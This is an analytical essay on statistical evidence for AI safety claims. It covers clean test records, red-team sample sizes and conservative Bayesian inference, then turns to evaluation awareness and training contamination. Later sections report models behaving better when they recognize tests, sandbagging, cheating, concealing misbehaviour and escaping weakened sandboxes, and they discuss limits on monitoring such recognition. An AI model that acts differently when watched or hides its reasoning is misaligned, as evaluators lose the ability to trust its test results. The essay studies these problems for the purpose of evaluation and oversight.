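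A second theorem shows that every starting set converges to the same limit if, roughly, each update brings any two sets closer together. Caprio and colleagues argue that a Bayesian method for neural networks meets this condition when its likelihoods stay between two positive bounds and the evidence is the same at every step. They acknowledge that evidence seldom stays the same in practice, and their result for changing evidence needs further assumptions.

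Even with repeated evidence, their claim that each update brings close sets closer seems too strong. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1. One person thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 0.9, and another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. After one head, these rise to about 8 and 50 per cent, so the gap grows from 9 percentage points to 42. Many more heads would eventually close the gap by bringing both near 100 per cent.

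Their simulation illustrates an easier case, in which the set consists of three normal priors for an unknown average, together with their mixtures. The true average is zero. The three priors are centred on 2, 3 and −2, with variances of 1, 2 and 2, and each observation has a variance of 1. If a hundred observations average exactly zero, the three centres move to 0.020, 0.015 and −0.010. Inertia does not occur because there is a limit to how much evidence it takes to shift any prior in the set.

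Excluding stubborn priors helps only if the data can distinguish the remaining possibilities. The data cannot distinguish them for the clinic that publishes every success and an unknown share r of its failures. Suppose half of a very large number of published results are successes. A member of the credal set that assigns probability 1 to one value of r will then converge to a true success rate of r/(1 + r), which is the formula from the Monty Hall problem with r in place of q. Because r can be anything from 0 to 1, the credal set converges to a range from 0 to 1/2.

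## Safety evidence when the conditions of use are unknown

Developers often test a system thousands of times before releasing it. If it never fails, they would like to conclude that it will rarely fail in use. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on how the test conditions compare with real ones.

"The system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses" is a composite hypothesis. If nobody knows how people will use the system, the same failure rate in use can arise in many ways, and some of these would make a clean test record much more probable than others would.

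### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a company tests an AI system that answers questions about medicines. It gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 independent tests. The hypotheses are:

- H0: the failure rate in use is 0.001 or higher.
- H1: the failure rate in use is below 0.001.

The example is invented, and its figures come from direct calculation.

Suppose first that the test questions have the same mix of topics and languages as real ones. If the failure rate is q, the probability of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. The best-fitting member of H1 is a rate of zero, and the best-fitting member of H0 is a rate of 0.001, so the generalized likelihood ratio is

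$$\frac{1}{0.999^{3000}}=\frac{1}{0.0497}\approx 20.$$

This is unusually good evidence for comparing two sets, because the test results are more probable under every member of H1 than under any member of H0. The results therefore cannot lower the odds on H1, whatever the prior. If H0 is true, the chance of a clean record is at most 0.0497, so the 1/k bound on misleading evidence also holds.

Now suppose that 2,970 of the questions were in English and 30 in Portuguese, and that Portuguese could make up anything from 0 to 20 per cent of real use. Let a and b be the failure rates in English and Portuguese, and w the Portuguese share of use. Then

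$$q=(1-w)a+wb,\qquad L=(1-a)^{2970}(1-b)^{30}.$$

The best-fitting member of H1 still never fails. But H0 now includes a system that never fails in English, fails on 0.5 per cent of Portuguese questions, and receives 20 per cent of its questions in Portuguese. Its failure rate in use is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The probability that it would pass all 30 Portuguese tests is 0.995³⁰ = 0.860. The ratio therefore falls from 20 to 1/0.860, or about 1.16.

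Much higher failure rates also remain plausible. A system that fails on 9.5 per cent of Portuguese questions would pass 30 of them about one time in 20. If Portuguese questions made up 20 per cent of use, its failure rate in use would be about 0.019, or 19 times the threshold.

People with different priors also can no longer agree on which hypothesis the evidence supports. A system that fails on 0.09 per cent of questions in both languages belongs to H1, but it would pass all 3,000 tests only 7 per cent of the time. The unsafe system with all its failures in Portuguese would pass them all 86 per cent of the time.

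### What more tests would buy

The table shows the effect of testing more Portuguese questions while keeping the 2,970 English ones.

| Portuguese tests, all clean | Ratio, H1 over H0 | Highest failure rate in use within a factor of 20 of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.16 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 0.0059 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 0.0020 |
| 600 | 19.5 | 0.0010 |

A million more English tests would leave the ratio at 1.16. Running more tests in the original proportions would help, but the company would need 60,000 in total to include 600 in Portuguese. Running 570 more tests in Portuguese would achieve almost the same result.

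The company could also find out how people use the system. Suppose it releases the system to a small group, and 5 of 500 randomly chosen questions are in Portuguese. Including this sample in the likelihood raises the ratio from 1.16 to about 12.7 without further tests, because so few Portuguese questions would be very unlikely if their true share were 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that later users resemble the small group.

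Nuclear engineers face the same problem with software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. At the British power station Sizewell B, this software faced 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The usual calculation for such tests assumes that each type of emergency is as common in testing as in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, remove that assumption. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of real emergencies and the software passes all nᵢ tests of it, then with confidence 1 − α the overall failure rate is at most

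$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The proof uses the fact that (1 − q)ⁿ is never more than e⁻ⁿ𐞥. The failure rates qᵢ that give a clean record a probability of at least α must therefore satisfy

$$\sum_i n_i q_i\le\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The total across types is fixed, so the failure rate in use is highest when the whole total is assigned to the type with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. In the medicines example, the formula gives 0.020, slightly above the exact value of 0.019. It also implies that the company's 3,000 tests provide only about as much evidence as 150 tests that match use, because Portuguese may be 20 times as common in use as in testing.

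Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five types of emergency and 3,000 tests, only six of them for the rarest type. If that type's share rises by 10 percentage points, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.040. The bound would rise only to 0.0022 with 300 extra tests of the rare type, and would stay at 0.001 with 300 extra tests of every type.

The method requires a complete list of types and an upper limit on the share of each. Reactor designers can plausibly provide these, but nobody has a comparable list of everything people will ask a general-purpose AI system. If the list omits a type of use, the tests may not cover it, and the system could fail every time it occurs. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when tests can certify a capability across several environments at once. It relates the number of tests required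 to the χ²-radius, a measure of the spread between environments.

### Clean red-team results

A red-team evaluation tries to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no harmful responses favours one harm rate over another twice as high. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, the result favours a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of 14. It favours 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by a factor of only 1.3. To reach a factor of 10, an evaluator would need 458 prompts for the first pair of rates and 4,602 for the second.

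A single harmful response can even support the lower rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, about five of the 520 prompts should produce a harmful response, so seeing only one favours 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by a factor of 6.8.

Kaur compares simple hypotheses, so the results depend on which lower rate is chosen. For 520 clean prompts, the generalized ratio for "below 0.1 per cent" over "at least 0.1 per cent" is 1.7, compared with 1.3 for exactly 0.05 per cent, and neither is strong evidence.

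Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt, which makes their results less informative than the number of prompts suggests. Suppose the 3,000 medicine questions consist of 120 families, each with 25 versions of one question. If the failure rate varies between families, failures will tend to cluster within them. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each family's failure rate from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the original ratio of 20 falls to about 4.4. If every version of a question always gives the same result, the company has in effect run only 120 tests, and the ratio is 1.13. The company cannot estimate the correlation from its test results alone, because they contain no failures that could cluster.

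Developers sometimes report too little for readers to correct the problem. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate of harm per response matters to them, and it cannot be calculated from the reported figure.

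Even with independent prompts, we could infer nothing about use without an assumption connecting testing to use. Kaur argues that all the harm could lie in a region that is very rare in testing but very common in use. The medicines example connects testing to use by assuming that the failure rate in each language stays the same and that Portuguese makes up at most 20 per cent of use.

Kaur also compares two public test sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure, similarity in wording averages 0.18 among the test prompts but only 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. The tests do not resemble ordinary use, as expected, since their designers wanted them to resemble attacks. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

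Better tests can matter more than additional ones. Suppose a team's campaign would elicit harm from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A campaign that elicits no harm favours "acceptable" by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the campaign would elicit harm from 85 per cent of acceptable models instead of 10 per cent, the factor is only 0.15/0.1, or 1.5. Evaluators therefore need to estimate both rates, for instance by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Even then, the estimate may be too high for a model that recognizes the test and changes its behaviour.

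### Concluding that a capability is absent

A developer may want to claim that a model cannot help someone carry out a dangerous task. No finite number of trials can show that the success rate is exactly zero. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore test whether the rate is below a chosen threshold. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website lists the paper without indicating whether it was part of the main programme or a workshop.

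The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at or above the threshold. If the threshold is 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a success to reject this hypothesis at the 5 per cent level. Fifty such trials are too few, because a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time would produce no successes in fifty trials 60 per cent of the time.

The test also needs enough power, meaning a good chance of supporting the claim when it is true. A model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent is well below the threshold, but it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one success in 299 trials. Allowing for one success requires 473 trials and raises the power from 74 to 92 per cent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations are underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

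They also propose a sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In the example, the evaluator could compare a success rate of 0.1 per cent with one of 1 per cent. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. If the evaluator claims absence only when the ratio reaches 20, the chance of a false claim is at most 5 per cent for any true rate of 1 per cent or more. This follows from the same betting argument as for e-values.

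With no successes, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 trials, 30 per cent fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. After one success, the evaluator can continue and claim that the capability is absent at trial 587 if there are no more successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 per cent when the capability is truly absent.

A developer who tests many capabilities has more chances to make a false claim. The Bonferroni correction, which the paper adapts to this setting, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With twenty capabilities and a 1 per cent threshold for each, the required number of clean trials rises from 299 to 597 per capability. The correction protects a developer who makes a separate claim about each capability. A single claim that all twenty are absent needs no correction if the developer makes it only when all twenty tests pass.

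None of these calculations covers users with better tools, more time or more skill than the evaluators. Use by such people is another context whose share of total use is unknown, and the trials may not have included it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian can combine failure-free tests with other evidence, such as checks on how engineers built the system, but usually needs a full prior over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed for safety-critical software, doesn't require a full prior. The assessor states a few constraints that the evidence supports and calculates the lowest confidence in safety under any prior that satisfies them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars.

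Suppose that, before testing the medicines system, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that its failure rate is at most 0.0001 but will say nothing more about it. Suppose also that the test conditions match the conditions of use. The calculation then takes three steps.

1. To make a clean record count as little as possible in favour of safety, the worst prior puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly 0.0001, the permitted rate that gives the lowest probability of a clean record.
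2. It puts the remaining 10 per cent at 0.001, the unsafe rate with the highest probability of a clean record.
3. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the initial odds of 9 by the likelihood ratio between these two rates:

$$9\times\frac{0.9999^{3000}}{0.999^{3000}}\approx 134.$$

The assessor can therefore be at least 99.3 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.001. This conclusion is useful and requires only one modest constraint, but someone has to justify the 90 per cent figure.

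The result changes if Portuguese makes up exactly 20 per cent of use and only 1 per cent of the tests. Under the worst prior, the acceptable system's failures can now be in English, where the tests would probably have found some, and the unsafe system's failures in Portuguese. The guaranteed confidence after 3,000 clean tests is 87.8 per cent, lower than before any testing. With 600 Portuguese tests, it would be 99.2 per cent.

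The drop means only that the constraint allows a prior under which a clean record would be bad news for most people. An assessor who considers that prior unreasonable needs evidence for another constraint, perhaps that the system's safeguards work equally well in both languages.

CBI can also predict future performance. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the lowest probability of further operation without failure across a collection of priors. For example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system never fails in its intended conditions. After any number of uses without failure, direct calculation gives at least a 97.4 per cent chance of surviving the same number again. If x is the chance that a faulty system survives the first period, this comes from minimizing

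$$\frac{0.9+0.1x^2}{0.9+0.1x}.$$

The minimum occurs when x is about 0.49. A lower x would make a faulty system unlikely to have survived the first period, and a higher x would make it likely to survive the second.

*Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to support gradual deployment. Operators begin with limited use, when they can predict safe operation only for a short period, and expand use as they gain experience. The prediction depends on each stage resembling the previous ones, so a sudden move into a new country would require a new argument.

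Assessors may also doubt that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes that doubt in the assessment and derives conservative bounds without assuming independence.

A worst-case calculation can still be too optimistic if the records lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, for example by braking. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and fails to intervene when needed twice. A less detailed log would show four errors without distinguishing the two kinds. They find that even conservative use of such data can produce dangerously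 optimistic conclusions. Similarly, in the medicines example, a log that omits the language of each question would give a ratio of 20 when the correct ratio may be 1.16.

Even a detailed log may not show which decisions were errors. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Investigators have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad do not model uncertainty about the result.

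### The biology uplift trial

Uplift studies measure how much an AI system adds to what people can already do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Failing to find uplift does not necessarily show that it is small, because a small study may miss a large effect.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, the participants attempted tasks that model the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

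The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of 77 participants with AI access succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Direct calculation gives these generalized likelihood ratios for different amounts of uplift:

| Hypotheses about the success rate with AI access | Ratio, first over second |
|---|---|
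| Lower than without it, against at least as high | 1.07 |
| Less than doubled, against at least doubled | 2.8 |
| Less than tripled, against at least tripled | 7.7 |
| Less than quadrupled, against at least quadrupled | 19 |

If AI access doubles the success rate, the best-fitting rates are 3.9 per cent without access and 7.8 per cent with it. The observed rates fit the data only 2.8 times as well as these, so the main outcome is weak evidence against doubling. The published 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI access, also includes doubling. If both groups had a success rate of 6 per cent, a trial would need about 400 people in each group to produce a ratio of 20 against doubling.

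The results for individual tasks are somewhat different. With AI access, 68.8 per cent of participants completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3 per cent without it. The generalized ratio is about 4.5 in favour of a higher success rate with AI access. The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was also higher with AI access for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

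Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model after the trial to combine the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is an average over a set of possible effects, and it depends on how the model relates the tasks. Their conclusion that the AI models did not substantially increase completion is reasonable if "substantially" means a large multiple, but the trial does not rule out a doubling.

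The 2025 trial also tested only particular models and users. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for molecular cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that made fewer of these mistakes could provide much more uplift. Adding participants to the trial would have given a more precise estimate of uplift under its own conditions, but it would not have put an upper limit on the uplift from later models.

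### How safety cases handle changed conditions

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A clean test record therefore needs an argument that connects the tests to that environment.

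Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give one such argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer would train it through debates in which one AI system challenges another's answers and a judge rewards the winner. The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
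2. Systems that play it well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. In use, the error rate will not rise above a limit ε.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The third claim addresses changes between training and use. The developer would keep training the agent throughout its use, judging its answers and actions by debate and regularly updating it. The actual mix of tasks would then shape the training, so the developer would not have to predict that mix.

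Suppose, for example, that an agent makes mistakes in 5 per cent of one rare kind of task and none in any other. If those tasks grow from 1 to 20 per cent of its work, its overall error rate rises from 0.05 to 1 per cent, although the agent has not changed. Suppose also that sabotaging a research project takes at least five bad actions, and assume the worst case, in which every error counts as one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least five errors in a run of 1,000 actions rises from about 1 in 6,000 to 97 per cent.

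Continued training reduces this risk only if the debates detect the errors and the updates come soon enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions before the next update can do little damage. Their agent works in an isolated data centre that the developer resets after each run, and each finished research paper undergoes a more extensive check.

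They say the third claim fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors could cause great harm before any correction. They also acknowledge that the sketch as a whole is not a strong argument with current techniques. One unsolved problem is how to show that a system has not held back its best strategies during training. The sketch identifies what a developer would need to establish about changed conditions but gives no measured value for ε.

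Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI, including the kind that Buhl and others have developed, rely too much on failing to find problems in a finished system. In aerospace, engineers justify an aircraft's safety through decisions made throughout its design, with test flights as only one part of the argument. A full safety case also continues after release, as people discover new hazards and revise the evidence.

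The criticism is fair where the tests cover only part of the intended use. Design decisions can limit failures in untested conditions, however common those conditions turn out to be. If the company in the medicines example blocks its system from giving doses in languages other than English, and the block works, the system cannot give a dangerous dose in Portuguese, no matter how many Portuguese speakers use it.

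## Safety evidence when training history or test recognition is unknown

In the medicines example, the company could observe its users to find out how much of its use is in Portuguese. Other unknown quantities lie inside an AI system or in its past. A system may behave better because it recognizes a test, or it may have seen the test questions during training. Either possibility means that a hypothesis about the system specifies only a set of possibilities, and more tests of the same kind may not narrow that set.

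### A thousand clean tests

Suppose evaluators give a system 1,000 opportunities to do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and it never does. They compare two hypotheses:

- Safe: the system never misbehaves.
- Unsafe: the system misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it does not recognize as tests, and in none of those it recognizes.

Let d be the probability that an unsafe system recognizes a test, and suppose it recognizes each one independently. It then misbehaves in a share 0.1 × (1 − d) of all tests, so its probability of a clean record is

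$$(0.9+0.1d)^{1000}.$$

A safe system is certain to have a clean record, so the likelihood ratio for "safe" over "unsafe" is 1 divided by the probability that an unsafe system has one. Direct calculation gives the following results.

| Treatment of d | Ratio after 1,000 clean tests | Ratio after 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| d may be 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d is at most 0.99 | at least 2.7 | at least 22,000 |
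| d is at most 0.9 | at least 23,000 | at least 4 × 10⁴³ |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 equally | 100 | 1,000 |

The first three rows use the highest d allowed, which is the member of "unsafe" that fits a clean record best. If d is 1, the unsafe system passes every test, and no number of tests can distinguish it from a safe one. The last row comes from averaging the probability over d:

$$\int_0^1(0.9+0.1d)^{1000}\,dd=\frac{1-0.9^{1001}}{100.1}\approx\frac{1}{100}.$$

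This average ratio grows only in proportion to the number of tests, because values of d close to 1 still fit the record. After 1,000 tests, 95 per cent of the weight within "unsafe" lies on values above 0.97. The result also assumes that d = 1 is no more likely than any other value. Someone who gives d = 1 a 10 per cent probability and spreads the rest evenly gets a ratio of 9.2, and further tests can never raise it above 10. As with the clinic's publication policy, the data cannot correct that weight.

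If d could be 1, the lowest ratio stays at 1 even after 9,000 more tests. Good evidence that d is at most 0.9 raises the lowest ratio to 23,000 without any more tests. With any cap on d below 1, further tests also raise the lowest ratio. For example, with a cap of 0.99, the same 9,000 tests raise it from 2.7 to 22,000.

### Shared recognition

These figures are based on the assumption that recognizing one test does not help a system recognize the next. Evaluators often build many tests from one template, with the same simulated tools and invented company, so a system that recognizes one may recognize them all.

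In the extreme case, an unsafe system recognizes every test with probability d and otherwise recognizes none. A system that recognized none would have almost no chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the probability of a clean record is almost exactly d and the ratio is about 1/d. If d is 0.9, the ratio falls from 23,000 to 1.1, and if the evaluators average over all values of d equally, it falls from 100 to 2. Adding tests does not help in either case.

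Between these extremes, the number of templates matters more than the number of tests. Suppose d is 0.9 and the system recognizes either all the tests from a template or none. A thousand clean tests give a ratio of about 8 if they come from 20 templates, and about 840 if they come from 100.

Recognition can also distort tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model might deliberately do badly in them, which researchers call sandbagging. In the previous section, an evaluator needed 299 trials without a success to reject a success rate of 1 per cent or more. The evaluator would need about 3,000 if the model could be deliberately failing a random 90 per cent of its trials, and no number would be enough if it could be deliberately failing all of them.

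### How often models state that they recognize a test

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can count how often this text mentions testing. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, tracks these mentions through part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model. That part used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, to improve o3's capabilities before any safety training.

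The researchers gave successive versions of the model a set of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Apollo Research and OpenAI first reported this result in September 2025. The model had not trained on alignment tests. It never wrote this on capability tests, so the increase was not a general tendency to mention alignment tests.

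Developers now often discuss evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

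Anthropic also looks for signs that a model recognises a test in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for interpreting these numbers reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of test recognition were connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

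None of these percentages is an estimate of d. The statements and the internal signs both depend on which tests the developer chose, and d concerns only recognition that prevents misbehaviour, whereas a model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse.

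### Why a stated rate is not an upper limit

A model can recognize a test without saying so. Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized" in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown by turn, meaning each of the model's contributions to a conversation.

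| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| None detected | 83.0% |

The model stated its awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns but showed clear internal signs of it in 6.8 per cent. Counting statements alone would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected.

The internal method also missed cases. The model stated its awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, and the method found clear signs in only about 27 per cent of those (0.3 per cent of all turns). If it caught the same proportion of all recognized tests, the model would have recognized a test in about 25 per cent of turns, not 6.8. This estimate is rough because it depends on a few rare cases and assumes that the method works equally well whether or not the model states its awareness. But it shows why the total of detected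 cases is not an upper limit on recognition.

Training may also teach a model to stop saying that it recognises a test, even though it still does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya track a broader category, metagaming, which includes any reasoning about how someone will score or monitor the model. In a test that tempts a model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of attempts late in o3's capabilities training to 2.7 per cent in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons or not to write down its reasoning about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which happened.

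Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe. Ivanov reports in a forum post that Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and said it could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model showed strong evaluation awareness. If d may be close to 1, withholding judgment about alignment is the reasonable response to clean results.

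### When results improve

In the example, the rate of misbehaviour in tests is m × (1 − d), where m is the rate in tests that the system does not recognize. A drop from 5 to 0.5 per cent could mean that m fell from 10 to 1 per cent while d stayed at 0.5, or equally that m stayed at 10 per cent while d rose to 0.95.

Mythos 5.2 is an example of this ambiguity. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

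The measured increase in awareness, from 35 to 43 per cent of audit transcripts, would explain very little of the drop. If d rose from 0.35 to 0.43, the rate would fall only from 21 to about 18 per cent. For recognition to explain the whole drop, d would have to rise from 0.35 to about 0.90. Either Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to break out of a sandbox, or it recognizes far more tests than Anthropic's tools detect. The comparison is crude because the audit and the sandbox scenarios were different tests.

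A small experiment gives some reason to take the less favourable explanation seriously. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat, and in some attempts added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 and 53 per cent respectively. The author calls the work very tentative, and a model may react differently to an explicit announcement than to its own suspicion. But unlike a count of suspicious remarks, the experiment measures an effect on behaviour.

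METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, draws a related conclusion from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If later models showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

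### What could put a limit on recognition

Interpretability tools could put an upper limit on d if researchers knew what share of recognized tests the tools miss. Suppose the tools flag 43 per cent of an evaluator's tests. If they catch at least half of all recognized tests, d is at most 0.86, and 1,000 clean tests with independent recognition favour "safe" by a factor of at least 1.3 million. If they might catch only 43 per cent of recognized tests, d may be 1 and the clean tests may provide no evidence either way. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by telling the model that some tests are tests, as peralice did, and checking how often the tools flag them. But recognition may be easier to detect when the model has been told about a test than when it has identified the test itself.

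Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment that inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The model then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and other misuse, while most other results changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests indicated, or that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, both in tests and in real use.

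If researchers could guarantee that suppressing test awareness kept d at or below 0.5, 100 clean tests would favour "safe" by a factor of at least 169. In ordinary tests d could equal 1, so even 1,000 clean results would not favour "safe" at all. The Opus 4.6 experiment does not guarantee this limit on d, because the intervention reduced stated awareness but had little effect on unstated awareness.

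OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a more realistic kind of test, in which a model continues real conversations from which the company has removed identifying details. When the task involves tools, another model simulates their responses. Mistakes in those responses can still reveal the simulation, and a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI has also built tests from incidents in its own use of a model, and reports that improvements on those tests carried over to safer behaviour in real use.

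A test can be realistic even when d is well above zero. If a model suspects a test equally often in real use, and behaves well whenever it does, its test results will still predict its behaviour. The difference between the two settings is what matters, and OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured it for six models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models stated that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of similar cases from real programming work.

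The effect on behaviour was the opposite of the one in the example. The test checked whether models respected warnings, and all six did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered. Models respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they correctly inferred the purpose, but in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

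The matching between test cases and real ones was approximate, and six models are a small sample. But the result means that an evaluator cannot assume that recognizing a test always makes a system look safer, so the set should also include systems that misbehave more in tests than in use. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models even though it gave inaccurate estimates of how often each one would misbehave.

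### Questions seen during training

Test scores raise a similar problem when a model may have trained on the questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 programming questions correctly. One hypothesis is that it can solve 80 per cent of such questions. Another is that it can solve only 50 per cent, but has seen an unknown share s of the test with its answers and gets all of those right. Under the second hypothesis, its chance of answering a question correctly is

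$$s+0.5(1-s)=0.5+0.5s.$$

If s is 0.6, this is 0.8, the same as under the first hypothesis. The ratio is then 1, and it would still be 1 if the model had seen the same share of 1,000 published questions and answered 800 of the 1,000 correctly.

Suppose instead that the developer can show that the model saw at most 20 per cent of the questions. The second hypothesis then allows a success rate of at most 0.6, and the score favours real ability by a factor of at least

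$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{80}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{20}\approx 9{,}400.$$

Averaging over every value of s equally gives a factor of only 5. Even this support comes from the equal weighting, because most values of s predict scores well away from 80 and so lower the second hypothesis's average likelihood. Someone who already suspected a share of about 0.6 would find no support.

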